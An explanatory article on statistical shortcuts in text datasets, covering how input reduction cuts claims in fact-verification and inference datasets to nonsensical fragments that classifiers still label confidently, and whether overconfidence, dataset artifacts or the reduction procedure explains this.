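# Statistical shortcuts in text datasets and why nonsensical fragments can predict labels

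## What does it mean for meaningless text to predict a label?

Text classification means assigning a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "supported" or "refuted" for a factual claim. Programs called text classifiers learn to do this from labeled examples. They often give the same answer even after most of the text has been deleted, including the words a person would need to answer. Researchers disagree about why. The models may have a flaw in how they assign confidence, or the remaining words may actually correlate with the label in the dataset, regardless of their meaning.

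Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023), in *Revisiting Pathologies of Neural Models under Input Reduction*, give an example from COVIDFACT, a dataset of claims about COVID-19. The evidence comes from a study in which patients with suppressed immune systems had a lower risk of moderate to severe respiratory distress. The claim is that their risk was higher. A classifier given both texts correctly predicted "refuted" with a confidence of 0.999. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi then cut the claim down to two words, "is associated", and left the evidence unchanged. The classifier still predicted "refuted", with a confidence of 0.904. The cut had removed the word "higher", which made the claim contradict the evidence, and any mention of immunity or breathing.

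The same evidence also comes with a true version of the claim, which has "lower" in that place. That version shrank to "upp moderate respiratory" and a full stop ("upp" is a piece of "immunosuppression"), and the classifier still answered "supported", at 0.999. The evidence was identical in both cases, so the difference between the two answers must have come from the fragments.

### Classifiers and their confidence

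A labeled dataset is a collection of examples, each paired with its correct answer, called a label. During training, a program compares the classifier's output with the label and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to make the correct label more probable. The trained classifier gives every possible label a probability, and these add up to 1. Its answer is the most probable label, and its confidence is that label's probability.

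With two labels, a classifier's confidence in the label it predicts cannot fall below 0.5. In the example, deleting words lowered the classifier's confidence in "refuted" from 0.999 to 0.904, leaving 0.096 for "supported". The odds in favor of "refuted" fell from about a thousand to one to about nine to one, so the deleted words did affect the classifier's confidence, even though it predicted the same label without them.

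### Two tasks and four datasets

The task in the example is fact verification, which means deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. Natural language inference (NLI) has the same form. The classifier decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (labeled "neutral").

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presented SNLI, the best-known NLI dataset, which has about 570,000 sentence pairs. The first sentence in each pair, the premise, is a photo caption. The caption "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". A caption about a man inspecting a uniform contradicts "The man is sleeping", and one about two smiling men leaves open whether they are laughing at cats.

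Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built FEVER from Wikipedia. It has 185,445 claims, each labeled supported, refuted or not enough information. Evidence that Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian island refutes the claim that it is Fiji's largest island. If the only evidence is that Shakira is a Colombian singer, the claim "Shakira is Canadian" gets the label "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships.

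In VITAMINC, a claim is paired with two nearly identical pieces of evidence that lead to different labels. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) gives the example of a Wikipedia sentence that put Toyota Prius sales at 4.7 million before an edit and at 5.264 million after it. The claim that fewer than 5 million were sold agrees with the old sentence and conflicts with the new one. The full dataset uses FEVER's three labels. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi used only the synthetic part, for which people rewrote evidence from FEVER, and its only labels are "supported" and "refuted".

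COVIDFACT, by Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2021), also has two labels. The claim "Oxford vaccine triggers immune response" is supported, and its refuted version replaces "triggers" with "inhibits". The salient word is the one that determines the correct label, here the verb. Of the 4,086 claims, 2,790 are refuted and 1,296 are supported. This imbalance matters for interpreting the results below.

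### Why the usual test cannot expose a bad rule

Dataset makers divide their examples into splits. COVIDFACT has 3,263 examples for training, 419 for development (comparing settings and picking the best) and 404 for testing. A classifier is not trained on the test examples, so it cannot score well on them by memorizing answers.

Datasets are usually split at random, so the test split resembles the training split in everything but the particular examples. Accuracy on the test split can show whether a classifier has learned something general about the dataset, but it is a poor test of whether the classifier has learned the task, because any regularity that runs through the whole dataset helps the classifier in both training and testing.

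Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate shortcut learning with pictures of stars and moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple neural network trained on these images did very well on new ones with the same layout. When the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout, because the moons were smaller. A high score on test images from the same source therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned shape, location or pixel count.

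Text datasets often keep all examples built from the same source text in a single split, so that a classifier can't benefit at test time from having seen that source in training. Bowman and colleagues did this with photo captions, and Thorne and colleagues did it with the Wikipedia pages behind claims. A classifier can still use habits of phrasing, because writers following the same instructions produced both the training and test examples.

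### Artifacts, shortcuts and valid patterns

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 claims, half of them refuted, and the word "officially" occurs in 100 claims, of which 80 are refuted and 20 supported. The word does not make a claim false, and a person would learn nothing from it. But a classifier that answers "refuted" whenever a claim contains "officially", and "supported" otherwise, is right on 80 claims with the word and 480 without it. Its accuracy is 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and it never looks at the evidence. It would do about as well on a test split from the same source. One word improves accuracy only slightly, but a classifier that combines hundreds of such words can be much more accurate.

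The lopsided count is an annotation artifact if it comes from the way the dataset was made, for example because the people who wrote false claims liked to make them sound formal. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) use this term in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* for patterns that arise when a writing task influences people's choice of words. A shortcut is a classifier's decision rule that works on the dataset without doing the task the dataset was meant to test, such as answering "refuted" whenever a claim contains "officially". An artifact is a pattern in the data, so a dataset can contain many artifacts that a particular classifier never uses.

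A valid statistical pattern is any feature that predicts the label on unseen examples from the same dataset, whether or not it makes sense to people. Such a pattern may not hold outside that dataset. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs. Dermatologists had put a ruler beside the spots they already suspected, so rulers predicted cancer in that collection and the classifier scored well. It would have been of little use on a photograph taken at home without a ruler.

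Larger datasets do not fix this. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, modeled the bias of dataset writers mathematically and found that when people choose examples in a biased way, the link between word and label remains however many examples they add. Real counterparts of "officially" include "not", "nobody", "no" and "never", which *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists as the strongest signs of contradiction for a model that saw only SNLI's hypotheses.

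A partial-input classifier is a model trained on only part of each example, such as the hypothesis without its premise (hypothesis-only) or the claim without its evidence (claim-only). The missing part is essential to the task, so any success must come from something else. The literature has several names for what these classifiers pick up. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists "statistical irregularities", "partial-input heuristics" and "annotation artifacts", but uses "hypothesis-only bias".

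A partial-input score has to be compared with a baseline. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier, based on words and word pairs, on SNLI hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0 percent of the test set correctly, while always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3 percent. Saakyan and colleagues report almost the same figure, 67.5 percent, for a claim-only model on COVIDFACT. But 274 of the 404 test claims there are refuted, so always answering "refuted" would score 67.8 percent. The SNLI score therefore shows that the hypotheses contain a great deal of information about the label, while the COVIDFACT score reveals none in the claims. Saakyan and colleagues take their result as a sign that their model learned no spurious link between claim and label. This is some evidence against the idea that fragments of COVIDFACT claims carry cues, although a model that falls back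 on the majority label may simply have failed to learn from some three thousand examples.

### Three explanations for the fragments

Whether a fragment is meaningless also needs to be tested. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi judged their fragments by inspection, but Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, had earlier shown fragments of SNLI hypotheses to crowd workers. When the right answer was entailment, the workers' accuracy fell from 76.4 percent on whole hypotheses to 27.7 percent on fragments, which is worse than guessing among three labels. Accuracy fell less for contradiction (76.2 to 60.6 percent) and neutral (55.4 to 52.7 percent), so "meaningless" overstates the case for some of those fragments.

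Feng and colleagues attribute the behavior to overconfidence. In one of their examples, the premise describes a man and a woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis describes two men dancing. When the hypothesis was reduced to the single word "dancing", which fits the premise, the model still answered "contradiction" with a confidence of 0.706. They compare such inputs to "rubbish examples" in image recognition, which a person would not put in any class but a model classifies with high confidence. Ordinary training doesn't include such fragments, so models don't learn to give them low confidence. On this account, the fragment gives no information about the label, and the model's high confidence is an error. Models whose confidence matches how often they are right should then show the behavior much less.

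Kruengkrai and Yamagishi reply that the fragments can carry valid statistical patterns of the dataset. "Is associated" may appear more often in refuted claims than in supported ones, either overall or when paired with certain kinds of evidence. The simplest pattern is the label imbalance: about 68 percent of COVIDFACT's training claims are refuted, so "refuted" is a sensible guess without other information. But the imbalance alone cannot account for the example, because it would not justify a confidence of 0.904. If the fragments do carry patterns, a new classifier trained only on fragments should be able to label fragments it has never seen.

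That prediction has a weakness, because the fragments are not a neutral sample of the text. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi made them by input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important token (a word or a piece of one) as long as the model's prediction stays the same. The procedure never uses the true label, but it uses the model's prediction at every step, and on COVIDFACT that prediction is right more than four times out of five. Which tokens remain, and how many, may therefore reveal the label regardless of what the tokens mean (selection leakage).

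Length alone could be enough to predict the label. On COVIDFACT's development split, supported claims shrank from an average of 19.7 tokens to 11.9, while refuted claims shrank from 20.5 to 3.1. A new classifier could do well on these fragments by counting tokens. Carter and colleagues found a related effect in images. When they kept only the 5 percent of pixels that mattered most to one network, that network classified 94.8 percent of the images correctly. A second network of the same design, trained separately on the same data, classified 25.8 percent correctly. That is better than chance with ten classes, but the second network could not use most of what the first had found in those pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that the dataset contains many different patterns and that each network learns different ones. The gap would also be expected if the selection had been tailored to the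 quirks of a single network.

These explanations concern different things (the model's confidence, the dataset, the procedure), and all of them can be true of one fragment. Suppose three quarters of the training claims containing "is associated" were refuted. The phrase would then be a real pattern, but a confidence of 0.904 based on it would still be too high. The fragment's length of only two words would be a further clue for anyone who knew how it was produced. Showing that well-calibrated models also keep their answers on fragments rules out overconfidence as the only cause, but it doesn't distinguish patterns in the dataset from leakage through the procedure. Distinguishing them requires choosing the words by some means other than the model's own answer.

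## How is a claim reduced until it makes no sense?

Input reduction scores how much each token in the claim or hypothesis matters to the classifier's prediction, then deletes the least important one. The classifier and the evidence or premise do not change.

### Scoring the tokens

Feng and colleagues define the importance of a word as the confidence that the model loses without it. If x is the input, y is the label the model predicts for x, and f(y | x) is the probability it gives to that label, then the importance of word i is

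f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i).

Suppose a classifier labels a claim "refuted" with 0.95 confidence. If deleting "never" lowers the confidence to 0.60, the importance of "never" is 0.35. If deleting "the" raises it to 0.96, the importance of "the" is −0.01, so "the" is removed first.

Calculating exactly how deleting each word would change the output takes one run of the model per word, and another round of runs after every deletion. A 20-word sentence could need about 200 runs. Gradients give an estimate with less computation. A neural network represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers, and the gradient gives the rate at which the output would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. Feng and colleagues take the dot product of a word's embedding and its gradient, multiplying each number by its gradient and adding up the results. This estimates how much the output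 would change if the whole embedding shrank to zero, which stands in for deleting the word. One pass forward through the network and one pass back give the estimates for all the words. The method assumes that the gradient stays constant as the embedding shrinks, which it doesn't, but Feng and colleagues report that it picked the same words for removal as the exact calculation.

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi use a different score, taken from *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), a software toolkit for explaining the predictions of language-processing models. The score is the norm of the gradient of the loss, meaning the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared components. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, here the negative logarithm of the predicted label's probability. The score measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in a token, in any direction.

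A norm has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a token that supports the prediction from one that counts against it. A word that counts strongly against the prediction gets a negative score with the dot product and is removed early, but with the norm it may get one of the highest scores and remain until the end. High confidence does not change the ranking when there are two labels. At a confidence of 0.999 all the gradients are tiny, but they have all shrunk by the same factor.

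Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) change more of the method in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*. They rank the tokens once using integrated gradients, which average the gradient over many steps between an all-zero embedding and the real one. They then replace the tokens with a mask symbol, lowest score first, until the label changes. In their sentiment analysis example, only the words "don't" and "like" remain from a negative text. A person would also call those words negative, so reduction doesn't always end in nonsense.

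### The removal loop

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi's version runs as follows:

1. Give the classifier the claim and the evidence, and store the label it predicts.
2. Calculate the gradient norm of every token in the claim, using the stored label in the loss.
3. Delete the token with the smallest norm.
4. Run the classifier again. If it predicts the stored label and the claim is not empty, return to step 2. Otherwise put the last token back and stop.

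These steps don't use the true label. If the classifier wrongly labels a true claim "refuted", the loop looks for a fragment that the classifier still labels "refuted". The classifier's accuracy on the fragments is therefore exactly its accuracy on the full claims. The loop guarantees this by rejecting every deletion that would change the predicted label, so the equal accuracy is not a finding about the fragments. The informative results are how short the fragments get and how confident the classifier remains. With three labels, its confidence could fall to just over a third without stopping the loop.

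The loop may not find the shortest possible fragment either, because it stops as soon as deleting the lowest-scoring token changes the label, even if deleting a different token would have left the label unchanged. To find shorter fragments, Feng and colleagues added a beam search, which follows several partly cut versions of a text at once. At each step it considers deleting any of the five lowest-scoring words. That number falls as the text shrinks, to four for a seven-word question and one for a text of four words or fewer.

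Kruengkrai and Yamagishi did not use beam search, which they list as a limitation. Some of their fragments may therefore be longer than necessary. They also count tokens where Feng and colleagues count words, so the lengths in the two papers are not directly comparable.

### Fourteen tokens become four

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi published every step in the reduction of one refuted claim from COVIDFACT's development split. The evidence is a report that the foundation behind the Raspberry Pi, a small computer, is increasing production to help ventilator makers meet demand. The claim is "Raspberry pi about to avoid ventilators for coronavirus victims". The classifier splits it into 14 tokens, breaking longer words into pieces ("ventilators" becomes "vent", "il" and "ators"). It predicts "refuted" at every step, down to the last four tokens, "ators for av irus".

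| Token deleted | Tokens left | Confidence in "refuted" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14 | 0.999 |
| R | 13 | 0.999 |
| aspberry | 12 | 0.999 |
| il | 11 | 0.999 |
| coron | 10 | 0.997 |
| pi | 9 | 0.995 |
| about | 8 | 0.997 |
| to | 7 | 0.989 |
| **avoid** | 6 | 0.986 |
| vent | 5 | 0.988 |
| victims | 4 | 0.989 |

The salient word, "avoid", is the eighth token removed. Removing it lowers the model's confidence by only 0.003, while removing "to" one step earlier lowers it by 0.008. Confidence rises slightly after "avoid" is gone.

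Saakyan and colleagues built COVIDFACT by collecting true claims from the titles of Reddit posts and generating refuted ones automatically. One language model picked out important words in a true claim, and another proposed replacements. A third model scored how strongly each altered claim contradicted the original, and the researchers kept up to three of the top scorers. A refuted claim therefore differs from its true original in a single word or expression, and both have the same evidence.

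Once "avoid" is removed, the remaining words in the Raspberry Pi claim should all occur in the true version too. The classifier would then have to label those words "refuted" whichever claim they came from. Words that a true claim shares with its altered copies do appear more often in refuted claims, because COVIDFACT has about two refuted claims for every supported one. But a confidence of 0.989 means odds of about 90 to one, far higher than that two-to-one ratio.

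The example is not unusual. The classifier labeled 333 of the COVIDFACT test claims correctly, and the salient word survived reduction in 165 of them, or 49.5 percent. Test claims shrank to an average of 5.8 tokens. If they started at about 20, like those in the development split, a random token would survive a little under 30 percent of the time. Reduction therefore favors salient words somewhat, but it still discards them in about half of the correctly labeled claims.

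In Kruengkrai and Yamagishi's examples from their other two datasets, the fragments keep more of the claims' meaning. The claim "Epistemology has nothing to do with the study of the rationality of belief" shrank to "nothing do", and the model's confidence in "refuted" fell only from 0.963 to 0.946. The fragment is ungrammatical, but it keeps "nothing", the word that made the claim false. "Aristotle tutored Alexander the Great" shrank to "otle tut", with a confidence of 0.991. Both pieces match words in the evidence, which includes the fact that Aristotle tutored Alexander.

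### What people make of the fragments

Feng and colleagues applied input reduction to SNLI, SQuAD and VQA, using a different neural network for each. In SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, the network marks the words in a paragraph that answer a question. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened the hypotheses in SNLI and the questions in SQuAD and VQA, but didn't change the captions, paragraphs or images. For SQuAD, they accepted a deletion only if the network still marked exactly the same words.

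The texts shrank to an average of 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. One SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", was reduced to just "did". The network still gave the correct answer (his Colorado Springs experiments), and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

A question can stop making sense after one word is deleted. One SQuAD paragraph describes where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practiced before a Super Bowl. The question asks about the Broncos, and "Broncos" was the first word removed. After that, the question no longer identified a team, but the network kept selecting Stanford University, where the Broncos practiced. Its confidence stayed around 0.9 until the question was reduced to "did practice Super ?", when it fell to 0.40 for the start of the answer and 0.50 for the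 end.

Feng and colleagues tested crowd workers on all three tasks, using 200 examples per task that the network had classified correctly. One group saw the original texts and another saw the reduced ones. In a separate test, workers saw an original with two shortened versions of equal length, one made by input reduction and the other by deleting words at random, and chose the version they preferred. A result of 50 percent would mean no preference. All figures in the table are percentages, and the SQuAD accuracy is an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

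| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

Workers' accuracy fell sharply on SQuAD, VQA and entailment examples, but by less than three points on neutral examples. A single word is not enough to confirm or contradict a caption, so "neutral" is a natural answer, and a worker who chooses it for lack of a better one will be right whenever the label is neutral. The small drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that neutral fragments kept their meaning.

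Workers still learned something from the SNLI fragments. Their accuracies on the three classes add up to 141 percent, compared with 208 for the original hypotheses and 300 for perfect performance. If they had learned nothing, they would have answered "neutral" equally often whatever the true label was, and likewise for the other two answers, so their accuracies would have added up to about 100 percent. The fragments had therefore lost more than half of their usable information, but Feng and colleagues' statement that reduced examples lack the information to support any label is too strong for SNLI. Contradiction held up best, perhaps because one word can be enough to contradict a caption.

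Feng and colleagues describe the workers' preferences as almost fifty-fifty, which fits SQuAD and two of the SNLI classes. On VQA, workers leaned toward the reduced questions. On the SNLI entailment class, they leaned toward the random deletions, which evidently left more of the words a person would want to keep.

A pattern in the dataset explains one of Feng and colleagues' smaller results at least as well as overconfidence, the cause they propose. They took 50 reduced SNLI examples from each class and gave them to a second network of a different design, which made the same prediction as the first in 81.3 percent of cases. A network that always gave the same answer would have agreed about a third of the time. If the fragments had worked only through quirks of the first network, the second should not have agreed so often. However, they did not test randomly chosen words for comparison, so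 the result doesn't show how much of the agreement came from the way the remaining words were selected.

### Which claims shrink the most

Feng and colleagues reported one average length per task. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi separated theirs by label. The lengths below are average numbers of tokens on the development splits. (Saakyan and colleagues give 14 words as the average length of a COVIDFACT claim, which comes to about 20 tokens.)

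| Dataset | Label | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDFACT | supported | 19.7 | 11.9 | 60% |
| COVIDFACT | refuted | 20.5 | 3.1 | 15% |
| FEVER | supported | 10.4 | 4.9 | 47% |
| FEVER | refuted | 10.9 | 4.9 | 45% |
| FEVER | not enough information | 11.4 | 1.9 | 17% |
| VITAMINC | supported | 10.7 | 2.6 | 24% |
| VITAMINC | refuted | 10.7 | 1.9 | 18% |

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi conclude that supported claims have to stay longer than the others for the classifier to keep its prediction. On COVIDFACT the difference is very large. On FEVER, supported and refuted claims end at the same length, and only undecidable claims become much shorter. On VITAMINC the gap is 0.7 tokens, and supported claims also shrink to almost nothing. Supported claims clearly stay longer than refuted ones only on COVIDFACT, the smallest of the three datasets.

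One suggested cause is the way people build fact-checking datasets. They usually start with true claims and alter them to get the other kinds, and the alterations leave artifacts that a classifier can use. This would explain the COVIDFACT results, but it would also predict shorter refuted claims on FEVER.

A default answer would explain the pattern better. If a classifier predicts one label whenever a claim contains little information, claims with that label can lose nearly all their tokens without changing the prediction, while claims with another label must keep enough tokens for the classifier to predict that label. On COVIDFACT the obvious default is "refuted", the majority label. On FEVER it would be "not enough information", which is also the correct response to a claim of two meaningless tokens.

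Sheikhi, Opdahl and colleagues (2023), in *Making Sense of Nonsense*, provide direct evidence of a default on a related task. They trained networks on ClaimBuster, a dataset of statements from US presidential debates, to separate factual claims worth checking from statements that make no factual claim. Unlike Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, they let the loop delete every token. For two simple networks, the loop deleted all the text in 76 and 70 percent of the 8,292 non-factual statements, compared with about 18 percent of the 2,764 check-worthy claims. The networks predicted "non-factual", again the majority label, from an empty text.

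VITAMINC's short fragments need a different explanation, because the same claim appears there with both labels, depending on the evidence. The two or three remaining tokens cannot determine the label without the evidence, which reduction leaves unchanged. "Otle tut" is a fair summary of the claim when read next to a sentence about Aristotle as a tutor, though it may look like noise on its own.

### Training on reduced debate claims

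Sheikhi and colleagues also tested whether the fragments could be useful by training classifiers on reduced ClaimBuster statements. They looked mainly at recall, the share of check-worthy claims that a classifier finds, because a missed claim is worse for fact-checkers than a false alarm. With fragments from one of their two networks, recall rose for all three classifiers. For BERT, a pretrained language model, it rose from 0.804 to 0.812 on the test split, while precision (the share of flagged statements that are check-worthy) fell from 0.839 to 0.789.

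That is weak evidence that the fragments help. BERT's gain of 0.008 is smaller than the variation between runs, which was more than 0.02. Fragments from the other network lowered recall in both classifiers that used them, in one case from 0.743 to 0.630. A classifier can also raise its recall just by flagging more statements, and Sheikhi and colleagues conclude that reduction pushes predictions toward "check-worthy".

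When reduction left a text empty, Sheikhi and colleagues restored the full statement, so most non-factual examples were whole sentences and most check-worthy ones were fragments. They compared the distributions of length and found no remarkable difference, but a model could still have used broken grammar to predict the label.

### Shuffling and other ways to break a text

Before Kruengkrai and Yamagishi's study, researchers had also produced nonsense by keeping all the words and changing their order. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 shuffled versions of each NLI example, reordering both sentences so that no word stayed in its place. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, correctly labeled at least one version of 98.7 percent of the examples in MNLI, a large NLI dataset with varied sources. With three labels and 100 attempts, random guessing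 would also nearly always succeed at least once. More tellingly, RoBERTa correctly labeled about 71 percent of the shuffled versions of examples it had labeled correctly in their original order.

Two NLI experts labeled 200 shuffled pairs, all of which RoBERTa had labeled correctly, and scored 58.1 and 37.8 percent. But shuffling leaves words like "avoid" or "higher" in the text, so a model can keep its answer by attending to the right words and ignoring their order. Input reduction is the harsher test because it can remove the word that determines the answer.

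Some current models also tolerate shuffled text. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the reasoning that three language models had written for competition mathematics problems, then had each model give a final answer based on the shuffled text. Accuracy was 78 to 91 percent with intact reasoning, 62 to 90 percent with shuffled words, and 1 to 16 percent with shuffled pieces of words. The models only had to extract an answer from completed reasoning, which is easier than judging a claim.

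*Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a similar procedure that deletes whole steps of a model's reasoning one at a time. On average it could remove 46 percent of the steps, and the answer stayed the same in 86 percent of cases.

The results are different when a fixed rule chooses the words. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) shortened questions for eight language models by part of speech. It first dropped words such as articles and prepositions, then kept only nouns, verbs and numbers, and finally only nouns and numbers, with a limit of 15 tokens. Accuracy fell as more words were cut and collapsed at the strictest level. The comparison with fact verification is imperfect because the questions included arithmetic and science problems, which need more of their wording than a two-way label does. But the fixed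 rule also didn't use the model to determine which words could be removed, while input reduction does so before every deletion.

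## Is the model simply overconfident?

Feng and colleagues trace the overconfidence to the standard training method, maximum likelihood. This method adjusts a model to give as much probability as possible to the correct labels of the training examples, and nothing in it lowers the model's confidence on a degenerate input such as "is associated".

The comparison with "rubbish examples" comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network gave a single digit more than half the probability for 98.35 percent of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8 percent in those cases, when ideally it would have spread its probability almost evenly over the ten digits. They attribute this to the nearly linear behavior of such networks, which makes outputs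 more extreme the further an input lies from the training data. This explanation fits text fragments less well because, as Feng and colleagues point out, noise images are far from anything in the training data, while a nonsensical question may be one deleted word away from a valid one.

### Measuring overconfidence

A confidence of 0.904 is too high only if the model is right less than 90.4 percent of the time when it is that confident. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, if it makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*).

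The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions:

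| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.06, or 6 percent. The formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so an underconfident model can have the same ECE as an overconfident one.

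A model can have a low ECE without making good use of its input. Since 67.8 percent of COVIDFACT's test claims are refuted, a program that always answered "refuted" with a confidence of 0.678 would have an ECE of zero on them. Input reduction would cut every claim to a single token, because the answer would never change. Something similar happens in practice. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) recalibrated the confidence of the code-generating model CodeLlama. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, fell from 0.459 to 0.248, but the new probabilities were hardly better than giving every program the benchmark's overall pass rate.

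### Penalties for confidence

Maximum likelihood training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is log(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. The loss is 0.105 at p = 0.9, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. It never reaches zero, so once a model labels all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the model more confident. Guo and colleagues observed the effect of this in an image classifier. Late in training, its test error fell from 29 to 27 percent, but its loss on test images rose because its probabilities became less accurate.

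However, this late phase does not explain the fragments. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on copies of their SQuAD network saved after every pass through the training data, and the early copies gave similar results.

Several methods discourage extreme confidence. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommend, is applied after training. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant, chosen using held-out examples, before converting them to probabilities. The other methods add a penalty term to the loss, and the coefficient β sets its strength. Let U be the average of log(1/p) over all labels, where p is the probability the model assigns to a label. Let H be the entropy, which is the same average weighted by p. H is largest when all labels are equally probable.

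- Label smoothing: cross-entropy + βU
- Confidence penalty: cross-entropy − βH
- Jeffreys penalty: cross-entropy + β(U − H)

Label smoothing is better known in another form, with training targets of, for example, 0.95 for the correct label and 0.05 for the other instead of 1 and 0. The two forms are equivalent up to a constant factor. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, tested the confidence penalty and showed how it relates to label smoothing. Both methods use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's output is from equal probabilities. This divergence depends on the order in which the two distributions are compared, and the two methods use opposite orders. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi proposed adding the two divergences, which gives the symmetric Jeffreys divergence.

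The penalties behave differently near certainty. With two labels, the added terms have these values before multiplication by β:

| Confidence | Label smoothing (U) | Confidence penalty (−H) | Jeffreys (U − H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.204 | −0.325 | 0.879 |
| 0.99 | 2.308 | −0.056 | 2.252 |
| 0.999 | 3.454 | −0.008 | 3.446 |

Raising the model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 1.146 to the label smoothing term but only 0.048 to the confidence penalty. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020) prove in *Generalized Entropy Regularization* that the label smoothing term becomes infinite if the model gives any label a probability of zero, while the confidence penalty stays finite.

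Each term can also be calculated on reduced claims. Feng and colleagues did this with the confidence penalty. The model learns the correct labels from full texts as usual, while the entropy term raises its uncertainty on fragments. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi extended the idea to label smoothing and the Jeffreys penalty.

### Better calibration, shorter fragments

If overconfidence causes the behavior, improving a model's calibration should make claims harder to reduce. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi tested this with RoBERTa-base, the smaller standard RoBERTa model, on COVIDFACT, FEVER and VITAMINC. They trained a model with each loss, chose β from four values using the development split, and measured ECE (in percent) and the average length of reduced claims (in tokens) on the test split.

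| Training loss | COVIDFACT ECE | Length | FEVER ECE | Length | VITAMINC ECE | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 15.2 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| With label smoothing | 9.8 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| With confidence penalty | 7.3 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| With Jeffreys penalty | 6.6 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

Every penalty lowered ECE on every dataset, and none made the fragments longer. In eight of the nine comparisons, the fragments became slightly shorter. On COVIDFACT, the Jeffreys penalty cut ECE by more than half, but the average fragment shrank from 5.8 to 5.2 tokens. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi give one figure per model and don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the small decreases may be chance, though the lack of any increase is harder to attribute to chance.

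The results on FEVER and VITAMINC also show that overconfidence on ordinary claims cannot be the only cause. The ordinary models were already well calibrated on both datasets, and they were slightly underconfident when their confidence was above 0.95, as it was for most predictions. They still kept their answers on fragments of about four tokens for FEVER and two for VITAMINC.

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) report a similar result in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*. They made MNLI examples meaningless in nine ways, including sorting a hypothesis alphabetically and deleting the half of its words that least affected the model's prediction. Crowd workers labeled 35 percent of a sample of the damaged examples correctly, close to chance, compared with 77 percent of the originals. RoBERTa-base gave the same answer as before the change on 79 percent of the alphabetically sorted hypotheses.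 Three calibration methods lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.11 to between 0.05 and 0.09, but hardly changed how often its answers stayed the same. On examples with reordered or copied words, that rate was 82.4 percent before calibration and 80.4 to 81.9 percent after.

### What the lengths leave open

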